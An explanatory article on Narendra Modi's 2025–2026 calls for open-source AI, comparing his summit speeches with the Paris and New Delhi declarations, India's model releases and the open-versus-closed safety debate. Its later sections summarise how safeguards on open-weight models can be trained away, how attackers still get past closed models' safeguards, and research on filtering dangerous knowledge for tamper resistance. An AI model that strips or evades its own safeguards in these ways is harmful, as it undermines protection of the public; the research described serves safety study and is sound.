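# Narendra Modi on open-source AI and shared AI models

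## Modi's calls for open-source AI in 2025

Narendra Modi has been prime minister of India since May 2014. Since February 2025 he has used international meetings to argue that countries should build artificial intelligence in the open and share it. His main concern is the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, for which he often claims to speak. He has also claimed that open code makes AI safer. In 2025 he spoke about AI at summits in Paris, Rio de Janeiro and Johannesburg. He mentioned open source in two of those speeches, in one sentence each, so the interpretation of his position depends largely on what "open" means.

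### What "open" means for AI

Programmers write ordinary software as source code. If the software is open-source, anyone may read, change and share that code without paying a royalty. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the standard definition. Its first rule, as reproduced in O'Reilly's *The Open Source Definition*, is that a licence may not stop anyone from selling the software or giving it away.

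AI models fit this scheme badly. A language model gets its abilities from training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model, but nobody wrote them, and people can learn very little by reading them. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with Linux, which people wrote line by line and can reliably rebuild from source code.

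The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024 to let outsiders modify an AI system as freely as its makers can. The definition requires developers to release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Developers must share the data they legally can, explain where to find or buy other obtainable data, and describe the rest in detail. A hospital could use that description to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients' records. Some critics want all the data released, but the Initiative says that requirement would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

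Many models that people call open fall short of this standard. They are open-weight models, which anyone may download, but the developer may keep the training code and data private. When volunteers tested the definition, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed, while Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private too, and sells or lends access to a service.

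| | What the user receives | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software | The source code | Run, study, change and redistribute it, including for money |
| Open-source AI | Weights, training and running code, detailed information about the data | Use it for any purpose, study it, change it, share it, and train something close to it from scratch |
| Open-weight model | Weights, usually with enough code to run them | Run the model on private machines and train it further, within the licence; not retrace how the developer made it |
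| Closed model | Answers from the developer's service | Send requests, on the developer's terms and for as long as the developer allows |

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, open or closed. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run and control without another country's permission. Downloaded weights may be enough for sovereignty if a government has the machines to run them, because it can keep using the model whatever the developer later decides. A government that rents access to a closed model doesn't have that assurance.

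### Public goods, weights and computing power

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can practically exclude people who haven't paid. A lighthouse beam is the textbook example. The published weights of an AI model come close. A ministry in Nairobi can copy the file without taking anything from the developer or anyone else, and once enough copies exist, nobody can recall them. A closed model's weights would be just as easy to copy, but the developer restricts access to them.

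Computing power is different because a chip that is busy with one user's request cannot process another's at the same time, and every request uses electricity. Sharing it therefore means dividing it among users, and someone has to buy more when demand grows.

Modi told a health conference in 2021, "Software is one area in which there are no resource constraints," according to the text on his website, narendramodi.in. In Paris in 2025, he listed computing power first among the things the Global South lacks, ahead of talent, data and money, according to the transcript on PMIndia, the prime minister's official site. Free weights would spare a poor country the cost of training a model, but it would still need machines to run that model for millions of people. An appeal to share AI can therefore mean sharing models, which is nearly free, or sharing computing power, which is expensive. Modi uses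 the phrase "global common good" for AI developed and shared for everyone's benefit, but it is unclear from the phrase which kind of sharing he means. It resembles the economists' term, but he gives it no economic or legal definition.

### Indian precedents

India had a policy on open source a decade before the Paris speech. The Department of Electronics and Information Technology's *Policy on Adoption of Open Source Software for Government of India* (2015) told government bodies to treat open-source software as the "preferred option" for new digital services. Suppliers who left it out of a bid had to explain why. Officials then had to compare open and closed products on grounds including lifetime cost, security and "strategic control". The department called compliance mandatory but allowed exceptions for urgent needs, missing expertise and specialised fields without a suitable open product.

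This policy mostly concerned what the state buys. In it, the government also promised to contribute to open-source projects "wherever appropriate". But *Game changer*, Alawadhi's 2021 report for the newspaper Business Standard, found that earlier government projects had used open-source technology without ever opening their own code.

Modi's other model is digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems, such as India's identity and payment systems, on which public agencies and private firms build services. India made it a theme of its 2023 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. In the New Delhi declaration, published by the G20 Research Group, the leaders agreed that such infrastructure "can be built on" open standards and open-source software, so each country is free to choose whether to use them. The German Marshall Fund's *The G20 Gathers* describes the India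 Stack, India's set of these systems, as open in the sense that anyone can build new software on top of it. The underlying code may still be private.

There was an argument over whether CoWIN, the platform India used to book and record Covid-19 vaccinations, was open source. On 5 July 2021 Modi told representatives of other countries that India was preparing to make CoWIN open source and that it would soon be available "to any and all countries". PMIndia's *PM addresses CoWIN Global Conclave* called the platform a "digital public good". R. S. Sharma, the official who led the project, later said, "we open-sourced the whole thing". But the government told the researcher Srinivas Kodali, in response to a freedom-of-information request, that only authorised partners could have the source code. Moneycontrol (2021) reported the exchange that October and quoted Sharma as saying that partners had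 to agree to limits on using the code and promise not to exploit it commercially.

That last condition alone breaks the first rule of the Open Source Definition. It also means CoWIN was not a public good in the economic sense, since the government could exclude people and did. The offer was still useful to the governments that accepted it. According to the UN Development Programme's *Winning Over COVID (CoWIN)*, the agency was supporting India's work to help countries including Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Vietnam and Guyana adopt the platform. Modi had called this open source, but India was sharing its software with other states by agreement.

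### Paris, 11 February 2025

Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. He began by saying that an AI app asked for a picture of someone writing with their left hand will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data.

Later in the speech, Modi said countries must pool resources and talent, develop "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency", and build good datasets "free from biases". He did not say what a developer should publish, or whether releasing the model weights alone would be enough.

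Modi's own example suggests that open weights alone would not provide trust and transparency. Anyone with access to an image model, even a closed one, can discover that it draws too few left-handers, but tracing the fault to its source requires knowledge of the training data. The Open Source Initiative says of open-weight releases that auditors can hardly tell where a bias came from without the training code and details of the data. If trust and transparency are the aim, Modi's argument supports open-source AI in the full sense, which is much more than most companies offer.

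It is also more than Modi himself offered. He told the summit that India was building its own large language model, and that the state and private firms were pooling computing power for Indian start-ups and researchers at an affordable price. He said India was "ready to share" its "experience and expertise", but he did not promise to release the model.

The AI Action Summit's declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), supported open AI about as strongly as Modi had. Its signatories agreed to focus on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks" and listed making AI "open" among their priorities. They defined neither phrase, limited the statement to civil uses, and left open models subject to each government's own rules. The closest match to Modi's call to pool resources was a new platform for public-interest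 AI, intended to support work on data, models, computing power and openness. India was one of its nine founding members, alongside France, Germany, Kenya, Nigeria and others.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed, including China, France and India. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) puts the number at 61, and a published list of signatories reaches 58 only by counting Estonia twice. The European Commission and the African Union Commission also signed. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. American companies made most of the leading closed models at the time, so the government best placed to press them for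 more openness had not signed.

### Rio de Janeiro, July 2025

In July the leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in Rio and issued a joint statement on governing AI. In a paragraph headed "AI Should be Open and Promote Innovation Ecosystems", they encouraged open-source development, partly so that researchers and organisations could "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems. They also encouraged "open foundational models", meaning large general models that others can build on.

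The BRICS leaders' statement was more specific than anything Modi said in 2025, since it named AI models as something to open. The leaders qualified this by asking for open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities" and, elsewhere, for a balance between openness and proprietary rights. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), a report for the Brazilian news agency Agência Brasil, fairly described the bloc as advocating open-source AI.

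Modi himself did not call for open-source AI in his BRICS statement. The PMIndia transcript has two paragraphs on AI, and neither mentions open source. He said that AI governance should give equal weight to resolving concerns and encouraging innovation. He called for "Responsible AI" and for global standards to verify digital content, so that people can tell where a picture or recording comes from. He then welcomed the leaders' statement as "a positive step". The Embassy of India, Cairo's *English Translation of Prime Minister's Statement during the BRICS Session* (2025) carries a warning that the English only approximates his Hindi, so individual words may be unreliable, but the translation is unlikely to have omitted a whole topic.

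The one shared resource Modi proposed was a BRICS repository of science and research that the Global South could also use. He compared it to an Indian scheme that gives the whole country access to academic journals, so he seems to have meant research papers rather than AI models. India therefore expressed its support for open-source AI in Rio through the joint statement, which Modi endorsed in one sentence without repeating its argument.

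### Johannesburg, 23 November 2025

Modi's remark that sounds most like a demand for open AI models came at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, in a session on critical minerals, decent work and AI. He began by complaining that technology's opportunities and resources were becoming "increasingly concentrated in a few hands". His remedy, according to the PMIndia transcript, was to promote "technology applications" that put people before finance, that are global rather than just national, "and that follow 'open-source' models rather than 'exclusive' ones".

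"Models" here means ways of working rather than AI models. The subject of the sentence is technology applications of every kind, and they follow the models, as a firm follows a business model. Modi's next remarks fit this reading. He said India had built the same vision into all its technology projects, and his first piece of evidence was the country's record number of digital payments.

PMIndia (2025) made the point less clear in its official summary, which describes technology "based on 'open source' rather than 'exclusive models'". A headline saying that Modi demands open-source AI models is even less accurate, because he did not ask any company or government to publish a model's weights. The headline has some basis, since he mentioned AI a moment later as one of the fields where India sees broad participation, and a principle for all technology presumably covers AI.

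Speaking directly about AI, Modi said India's approach rests on equitable access, training for the whole population and responsible deployment. On access, he spoke of high-performance computing to bring AI to every district and every language. Computing is expensive to share, and he was describing sharing it within India.

He also proposed a "global compact on AI" whose principles would include effective human oversight, transparency and safety by design (building in safeguards from the start). He wanted strict bans on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He also wanted systems that affect people's lives, security or trust to be open to audit, and humans to keep final responsibility for decisions.

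Open source is not among these principles. Transparency is the closest, but a company can let an auditor inspect a closed model without publishing anything. The bans on misuse may even conflict with open release, because a developer that has released its model's weights cannot cut off a user who breaks the rules. Modi did not address this possible conflict in Johannesburg or say who would draft or enforce the compact. He invited every G20 country to the AI Impact Summit, which India was to host in February 2026.

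## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South. In 2025 Modi had devoted only a sentence at a time to open source. In his address to the summit on 19 February he argued for it, though in fewer than a hundred words.

### Modi's argument for sharing AI

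Modi spoke in Hindi, and PMIndia published an official English text. He started from the saying that sunlight is the best disinfectant, which he took to mean that transparency is the greatest safeguard. He said that some countries and companies, which he didn't name, regard AI as a "strategic asset" and think they must develop it confidentially. India, he said, believes that AI "will benefit the world only when it is shared". He argued that if code is open, millions of young people can make it "safer and better". He concluded that everyone should resolve to develop AI as a "Global Common Good".

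The claim that AI helps the world *only* when shared is too strong, because a farmer who gets good advice from a closed model also benefits. A weaker claim is easier to defend. The developer of a closed model decides who may use it and at what price, so the benefits reach only the people the developer chooses to serve. This weaker claim would fit Modi's complaint in Johannesburg about technology in too few hands.

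It is less clear what he meant by code. If a developer published its code but kept the weights, those young people would have nothing to run unless they could afford to train a model themselves. The argument works much better if "code" includes the weights, but Modi didn't say that it does. (Whether openness really makes AI safer is a separate question, and he offered no evidence on it.)

Modi didn't offer poor countries any of the computing power they would need to run shared models. He closed by inviting his audience to design and develop AI in India and deliver it to the world, which is closer to an exporter's pitch than an offer to share resources.

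### MANAV and the ownership of data

In the same speech Modi presented India's vision for AI under the acronym MANAV, the Hindi word for human. Its five parts are:

- **Moral and ethical systems:** developers should build AI on ethical guidelines.
- **Accountable governance:** the rules should be transparent and the oversight robust.
- **National sovereignty:** "Data belongs to those who generate it."
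- **Accessible and inclusive:** AI should multiply what people can do, and nobody should monopolise it.
- **Valid and legitimate:** AI must be lawful and verifiable.

Open source is not one of the five. Accessibility is the closest to it, and national sovereignty may conflict with it, because an AI system depends on data that somebody would have to share.

Speech recordings show how hard it is to say who "generates" data. Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes how companies such as Karya recruit freelancers to record themselves speaking local dialects, have the recordings transcribed, and pass them to groups that build open Indian datasets. Modi's explanation suggests that the speaker generates this data, but his heading suggests that the nation does. A speaker who owns her recording can agree to its publication, but if India owns it, the government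 could keep it in the country against her wishes. Once the dataset is open, a foreign company can use it to train a closed model and sell her the result.

A government could avoid much of this conflict by sharing models and keeping data. The Open Source AI Definition allows this for data that developers can't legally share, which it lets them describe instead. Amanda Brock, who runs the British open-technology nonprofit OpenUK, defined AI sovereignty as the practical ability to adapt, deploy and govern AI on one's own terms, according to CiOL's *At India's AI Impact Summit, OpenUK makes the case for open source*. Her definition also reconciles the two aims, since a country that publishes a model's weights loses no sovereignty and the countries that download them gain some. Modi didn't say which kind of sovereignty he meant.

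### What governments endorsed

The summit's joint statement, the New Delhi Declaration, is much more cautious than Modi's speech. The table compares the speech with the declaration's text (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

| Modi's address | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|
| AI helps the world only when it is shared | AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares its *benefits* |
| Open code makes AI safer and better | Open-source applications, "where appropriate", can help AI spread and adapt; the clause on security doesn't mention openness |
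| Some countries and companies develop AI in secret | Nothing on secrecy; a favourable mention of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Data belongs to those who generate it | Respect for "national sovereignty"; nothing on data |
| Nobody should monopolise AI | Affordable access to AI resources is important |
| Content needs authenticity labels and watermarks | "Technical solutions", without saying which |
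| AI should be a global common good | The phrase doesn't appear |

The change in the first row matters because a company can share the benefits of AI by selling a cheap service without giving anyone else the model.

The open-source clause is narrow too. It covers "open-source AI applications", and an application is the program a person uses, which may be separate from the model it runs on. If a ministry published the code of a farming-advice app that sent every question to a closed American model, the app would be open source, but the ministry would still depend on the American company. The declaration doesn't mention AI models or call for the release of their weights.

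The New Delhi wording on open models was weaker than that of the Paris statement of 2025, which had at least named "open AI models". Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an article for the think tank Carnegie India, still considers New Delhi a step beyond Paris, partly because the United States and Britain joined this time. New Delhi did win wider support, but the weaker wording may have made it easier for those two countries to join.

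The ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Press reports usually give the number as 88. The list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia, but not Nigeria or South Africa, two of the largest economies in Africa.

### Three voluntary schemes

The declaration mentions three schemes for sharing, and they share quite different things.

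The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI sets out principles for access to "foundational AI resources" and is meant to support local innovation. The declaration describes the charter as voluntary and non-binding, and the charter doesn't require anyone to share chips or models.

The Global AI Impact Commons shares examples of AI that has worked somewhere and might work elsewhere. A health ministry could use it to learn how another country screens for tuberculosis, and then copy the approach. It could copy the software too only if the software's owner allowed it.

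The Trusted AI Commons is for tools, benchmarks (standard tests) and good practice in making AI secure and reliable. It is the closest of the three to Modi's argument about safety, because the declaration says everyone should be able to access and adapt the material. But OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) said the commons might benefit from a clearer commitment to open source.

The charter and a framework for the Trusted AI Commons have been written, but it is unclear whether either of the two commons was operating by December 2026. In May, South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, still said the summit's results needed "effective implementation".

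None of the schemes includes money for computing power. In New Delhi, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a $3 billion global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. South Centre traces the idea to a UN advisory body, so it predates the summit.

### American and open-source reactions

The United States endorsed the declaration, but on the last day of the summit Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit*. The two positions are compatible because the declaration isn't binding, but the US position leaves little room for the "global compact on AI" that Modi had proposed in Johannesburg.

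Kratsios disagreed with India over sovereignty. He wasn't attacking open source, and OpenUK counted the American ambassador among its supporters at the summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan's (2026) report for Fortune, quotes Kratsios as saying that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", and that complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for any country. He wanted countries to build on American technology.

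Kratsios is right that hardly any country could make its own chips, data centres and models, but a government that builds on a closed American model depends on the supplier's continued permission to use it. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". This dependence is real, though Mensch also had a commercial reason to raise it, since Mistral sells an alternative to American models.

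Linda Griffin, vice-president for global policy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly that open source had been "vilified as a security risk" at the first summit, in 2023, and that the New Delhi summit brought "undeniable recognition" of its role. She also said that voluntary agreements mean nothing unless somebody tracks progress against a benchmark. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that a state concerned about sovereignty can't credibly pay for a foreign closed system while neglecting domestic and open alternatives.

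Brock welcomed the leaders' support but thought they didn't understand what open source is or how to make it succeed. Speakers at the summit had used "open source", "open weights" and "digital public good" almost interchangeably, and her report warned of "open washing", or calling something open source when it isn't. Her main example was a company the Indian government had funded.

### What India shares

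Modi's government shares AI in several ways, mostly within India. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion), supplies developers with subsidised computing. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the summit that the common platform had 38,000 chips, with another 20,000 to come, and described computing as a "public good". The subsidy helps companies that couldn't otherwise afford to train a model, though computing isn't a public good in the economists' sense.

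AIKosh, the government's repository of models and datasets, is the part of Indian practice that most resembles what Modi recommends. In December 2026, it listed Indian models alongside small ones from Google and Microsoft. But the site recorded no downloads of one listed model, EKA-1, which Soket AI built with support from the IndiaAI Mission and which has 26 billion parameters (weights).

Bhashini, the government's language platform, translates between India's languages. Mittal describes it as a combination of multilingual datasets and models, some open and some proprietary. Some of its text-to-speech models are on AIKosh in a 287-megabyte package, small enough for an ordinary laptop. A foreign government could therefore reuse parts of Bhashini without buying special machines.

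Around the summit, BharatGen unveiled Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model, and said it was open-sourcing its models through the sharing site Hugging Face, according to ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models*. Sarvam AI's release was the largest and the most disputed.

### The dispute over Sarvam's licence

OpenUK puts government funding for Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, at 220 crore rupees (about $24 million) and says the government promised in 2025 that the resulting models would be open source. On 18 February 2026, during the summit, Sarvam launched two language models, one with 30 billion parameters and one with 105 billion. The company said it would release both as open source (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*, Business Today).

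OpenUK published its report five days later. It quoted a Sarvam licence under which any commercial use needed "explicit written permission from Sarvam AI", and concluded that the models were neither open source nor open-weight. Such a licence breaks the Open Source Definition, as the terms for CoWIN's code had. Maginative's *Sarvam AI Launches Open-Weights Sarvam-2B Model and Suite of AI Products* described a similar condition on an earlier, much smaller Sarvam model, even though its headline called that model "open-weights".

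But OpenUK described the licence as covering small models that it called "Kaze and Edge", and it isn't clear that the same terms ever applied to the two large ones. OpenUK also noted that Sarvam planned an open-weight release for the following week.

That release came on 6 March, two weeks after the summit. The government's listing, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026), gives that date and the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that allows anyone to use, alter and sell the material. The model card on Hugging Face, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b*, names the Apache licence too. Brock therefore had good grounds for her complaint in February, but it has not applied to the two large models since March. Mittal's article for Carnegie India correctly reports the Apache licence but wrongly places both the release and the summit in March.

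Despite their unusually generous licence, the models are open-weight rather than fully open-source by the Open Source Initiative's standard. In its announcement, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, Sarvam AI offers the weights, sample code for running them and a set of test questions. It says it trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and lists broad categories of data, such as web pages, code and mathematics. It prepared the data in-house and doesn't offer the data itself, a detailed inventory of it or the full training code.

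Sarvam's models are still a contribution. The company built them for 22 Indian languages, and several of those, including Bengali, Tamil, Nepali and Urdu, are also major languages in neighbouring countries. A ministry in Dhaka could adapt the larger model without asking permission. A ministry in Nairobi would have less use for it, because the listing doesn't include any African languages.

Neither is a frontier model. Sarvam compared the larger one with older systems such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and acknowledged that other laboratories train their newest models with far bigger budgets. The larger model scored 68.3 to Gemini's 49.7 on a test of customer-service tasks, but 45.0 to Gemini's 48.9 on a test of fixing real software.

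### The cost of running a free model

Anyone can download Sarvam's larger model for nothing. To run it at full speed, a computer has to hold all the weights in its chips' memory, and the amount is easy to estimate:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The model has about 105 billion parameters, and the standard version stores each one in two bytes, so it takes up about 210 gigabytes. The same calculation gives 60 gigabytes for Sarvam's smaller model, which has 30 billion parameters. This is close to the file size AIKosh lists, 59.92 gigabytes.

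Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Three would barely hold the larger model's weights, and processing text takes additional memory that grows with the number of users. Sarvam's examples spread the model over four or eight chips.

Sarvam AI's cheaper version, *sarvam-105b-fp8*, stores each parameter in one byte. This halves the memory required to 105 gigabytes but reduces precision somewhat. Sarvam's example for this version uses two chips.

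The model's design doesn't reduce these figures. The model is a "mixture of experts", so it uses only about 10 billion of its 105 billion weights for each token. That saves a lot of calculation, but all the weights have to stay available because the next token may need different ones.

A user must therefore buy or rent several data-centre chips, pay for the electricity, and find engineers who can make everything work. The engineering was not trivial in March 2026. Open Source For You's *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction* (2026) reported that early developers had found gaps in the tools for deploying the models. Sarvam's instructions for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, listed a "hard" installation and an "easy" one that involved patching the program.

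Even Sarvam had trouble finding enough computing power. It launched a chat app on the larger model in February. Outlook Business' *Sarvam Launches Indus Chat App as Interface for its AI Models* reported that the company used a waitlist to limit demand on its machines in India.

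## Whether open code makes AI safer

In New Delhi, Modi said that when code is open, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better". He was a little more cautious in a first-person text on the website of the Indian embassy in Sweden, writing that open platforms "can help" young people make technology safer.

The argument comes from open-source software. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the American programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. Raymond argued that people notice different things, so if enough people look at a program, a mistake that baffles its author will be obvious to someone else. Torvalds added that the person who finds a bug usually isn't the one who fixes it, and that finding it is the harder job.

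### Repairing software and repairing weights

Raymond was writing about code that people can read. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so repairing a model differs from repairing a program at every step.

| Step | Open-source software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Someone spots the faulty lines, or traces a crash back to them | Testers notice bad answers, but can't point to the weights responsible |
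| Fixing it | A programmer changes the lines, and others check the change by reading it | Someone trains the model further, then tests it again, because training can alter other behaviour |
| Distributing the fix | The project publishes a new version | The developer publishes a new set of weights |
| Installing it | Users update, mostly to protect themselves | Users replace the old weights or keep them, as they prefer |

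Volunteers can take part in the second step, but they may do damage without noticing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A student who adapts a model to Marathi could therefore make it less safe by accident. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the dangers of openness.

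The analogy with software fails most seriously at the last step, when users have to install the fix. Developers can't recall downloaded copies of either software or models, but a bug in a web browser mainly threatens the person using it, who has a good reason to update. If a model's flaw is that it helps people attack others, the users who matter most are the ones who want to keep the old copy, and releasing a safer version doesn't stop them from using it.

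Modi's argument therefore works badly for dangerous abilities but better for some other flaws, such as bad medical advice in Tamil. Clinics using a model with that flaw will want the corrected version, and volunteers could well produce one.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Even in ordinary software, finding flaws no longer seems to be the harder job. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to search important software for security flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of those flaws.

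Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November, and Poireault (2026) reports his count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, for Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic had claimed 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. The ledger marked 217 of these as fixed, or about 4%. Another 4,866 had been reported to the people who maintain the projects, and Anthropic had yet to report the other 193. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes.

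The ledger undercounts repairs. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without the fixes appearing in it, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, an article for the German site KIberblick.

Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 and had analysed 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 weren't security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. Anthropic has also struggled to check its findings. It said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

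The projects lack people skilled enough to judge a report and write a good fix. Some of Modi's millions of young people could learn those skills, which would help a great deal, but untrained volunteers with AI tools would mostly lengthen the queue. According to Mittal, speakers at the New Delhi summit complained that low-quality AI-written code was already wasting maintainers' time.

Glasswing supports part of Modi's argument, since Anthropic could search these projects only because their code was open. But Anthropic searched them with a closed model and decides who else may use it.

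### The case for openness

The best arguments for open weights concern research rather than quick repairs. Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, because a researcher who wants to know how a model produces an answer has to examine the numbers inside it. A closed model's developer decides who gets that access. Mittal reports an argument from the summit that this gives a few companies control over who can investigate the strongest models, and therefore over who can advise governments about them.

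Another good reason to share models is that it helps people test them in more languages. Speakers in New Delhi said that standard tests tend to measure general performance and miss failures in languages with little training data. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Santali, an Indian language with several million speakers. A team in Jharkhand could discover this through a closed service too, if the service let them run such tests. With the weights, they need no permission, the model can't change during their work, and they can try to correct the fault themselves. The summit's Trusted AI Commons could then share their tests. Mittal relays a warning from the discussions that people can use an open testing tool and still keep their findings secret.

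Open-weight models also help protect privacy, because a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to a foreign company. A bank under attack can use one to investigate the break-in even if its usual supplier is unavailable. That is a realistic worry, since the American order of June 2026 briefly cut foreign users off from the strongest closed models.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most authoritative assessment, accepts most of this case. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, India among them. The report calls open weights critical for letting most of the world take part in developing AI. It also says that when more people can study a model, they are more likely to find harmful flaws, "though this is not guaranteed". This is a reasonable but much weaker version of Modi's claim.

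### The case against openness

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the company running a closed model can also add filters, watch for abuse and ban users. Once the weights are public, users can run the model without those controls and train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them, but Tse and colleagues point out that one capable group can do it and publish the result for everyone else.

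The developer also can't see what people do with the model, so it can't detect a pattern of misuse or trace an attack to the person responsible. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which will stop many casual users, but determined people can find a copy elsewhere.

Closed models aren't safe either. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the models' safeguards at a high rate, and that thieves could steal the weights, although no theft had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. The advantage of a closed model is that when somebody finds a way around its safeguards, the developer can block it for every user at once.

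### A safeguard meant to survive release

Developers could avoid much of this problem if they could build safeguards that users can't remove. One promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The team compiled a list of terms from biology papers related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They then compared models trained on the filtered data with one trained on everything. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used a harmless public multiple-choice test on related biology.

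The filtered models did much worse on this test and about as well on unrelated ones. The team then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on relevant text. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. A few hundred steps are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards that developers add after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

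A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood every attack. The tested models were also small. Sarvam's larger model, which isn't a frontier model, has about 15 times as many parameters.

Two follow-ups were encouraging. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better as the models grew. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. Restoring that knowledge to a one-billion-parameter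 model took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse in their runs. It would therefore be unwise to rely on filtering alone when releasing a dangerous model.

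This is also one of the best examples of Modi's argument in practice. O'Brien and colleagues had published their models, so outsiders could test the safeguard and find a weakness in it. The models were too weak to put anyone at risk while the researchers argued about them.

Filtering will probably help less against cyberattacks than against biological ones. A model can be good at programming without knowing much about biological viruses, but the skill of finding security flaws is useful for both fixing and exploiting them, so a developer who removed it would also take it away from defenders.

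### Marginal risk

Whether a particular release is too dangerous depends on what people can already do without it. Researchers call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk of a release = risk to society with the release − risk to society without it

The marginal risk of releasing a small language model openly is usually close to zero. A fraudster might use it to write convincing emails, but plenty of free models can already do that. The benefits, such as better service in a neglected language, can easily outweigh the added risk. India's own releases are much closer to these small models than to frontier models, so Modi's enthusiasm for openness is easy to defend in their case.

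The calculation is very different for a frontier model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. The developer of a closed model with this ability can monitor its users and turn some away. Anthropic, for example, sorts access to its bug-hunting models into three tiers, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. An open release gives everyone the same access, so Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

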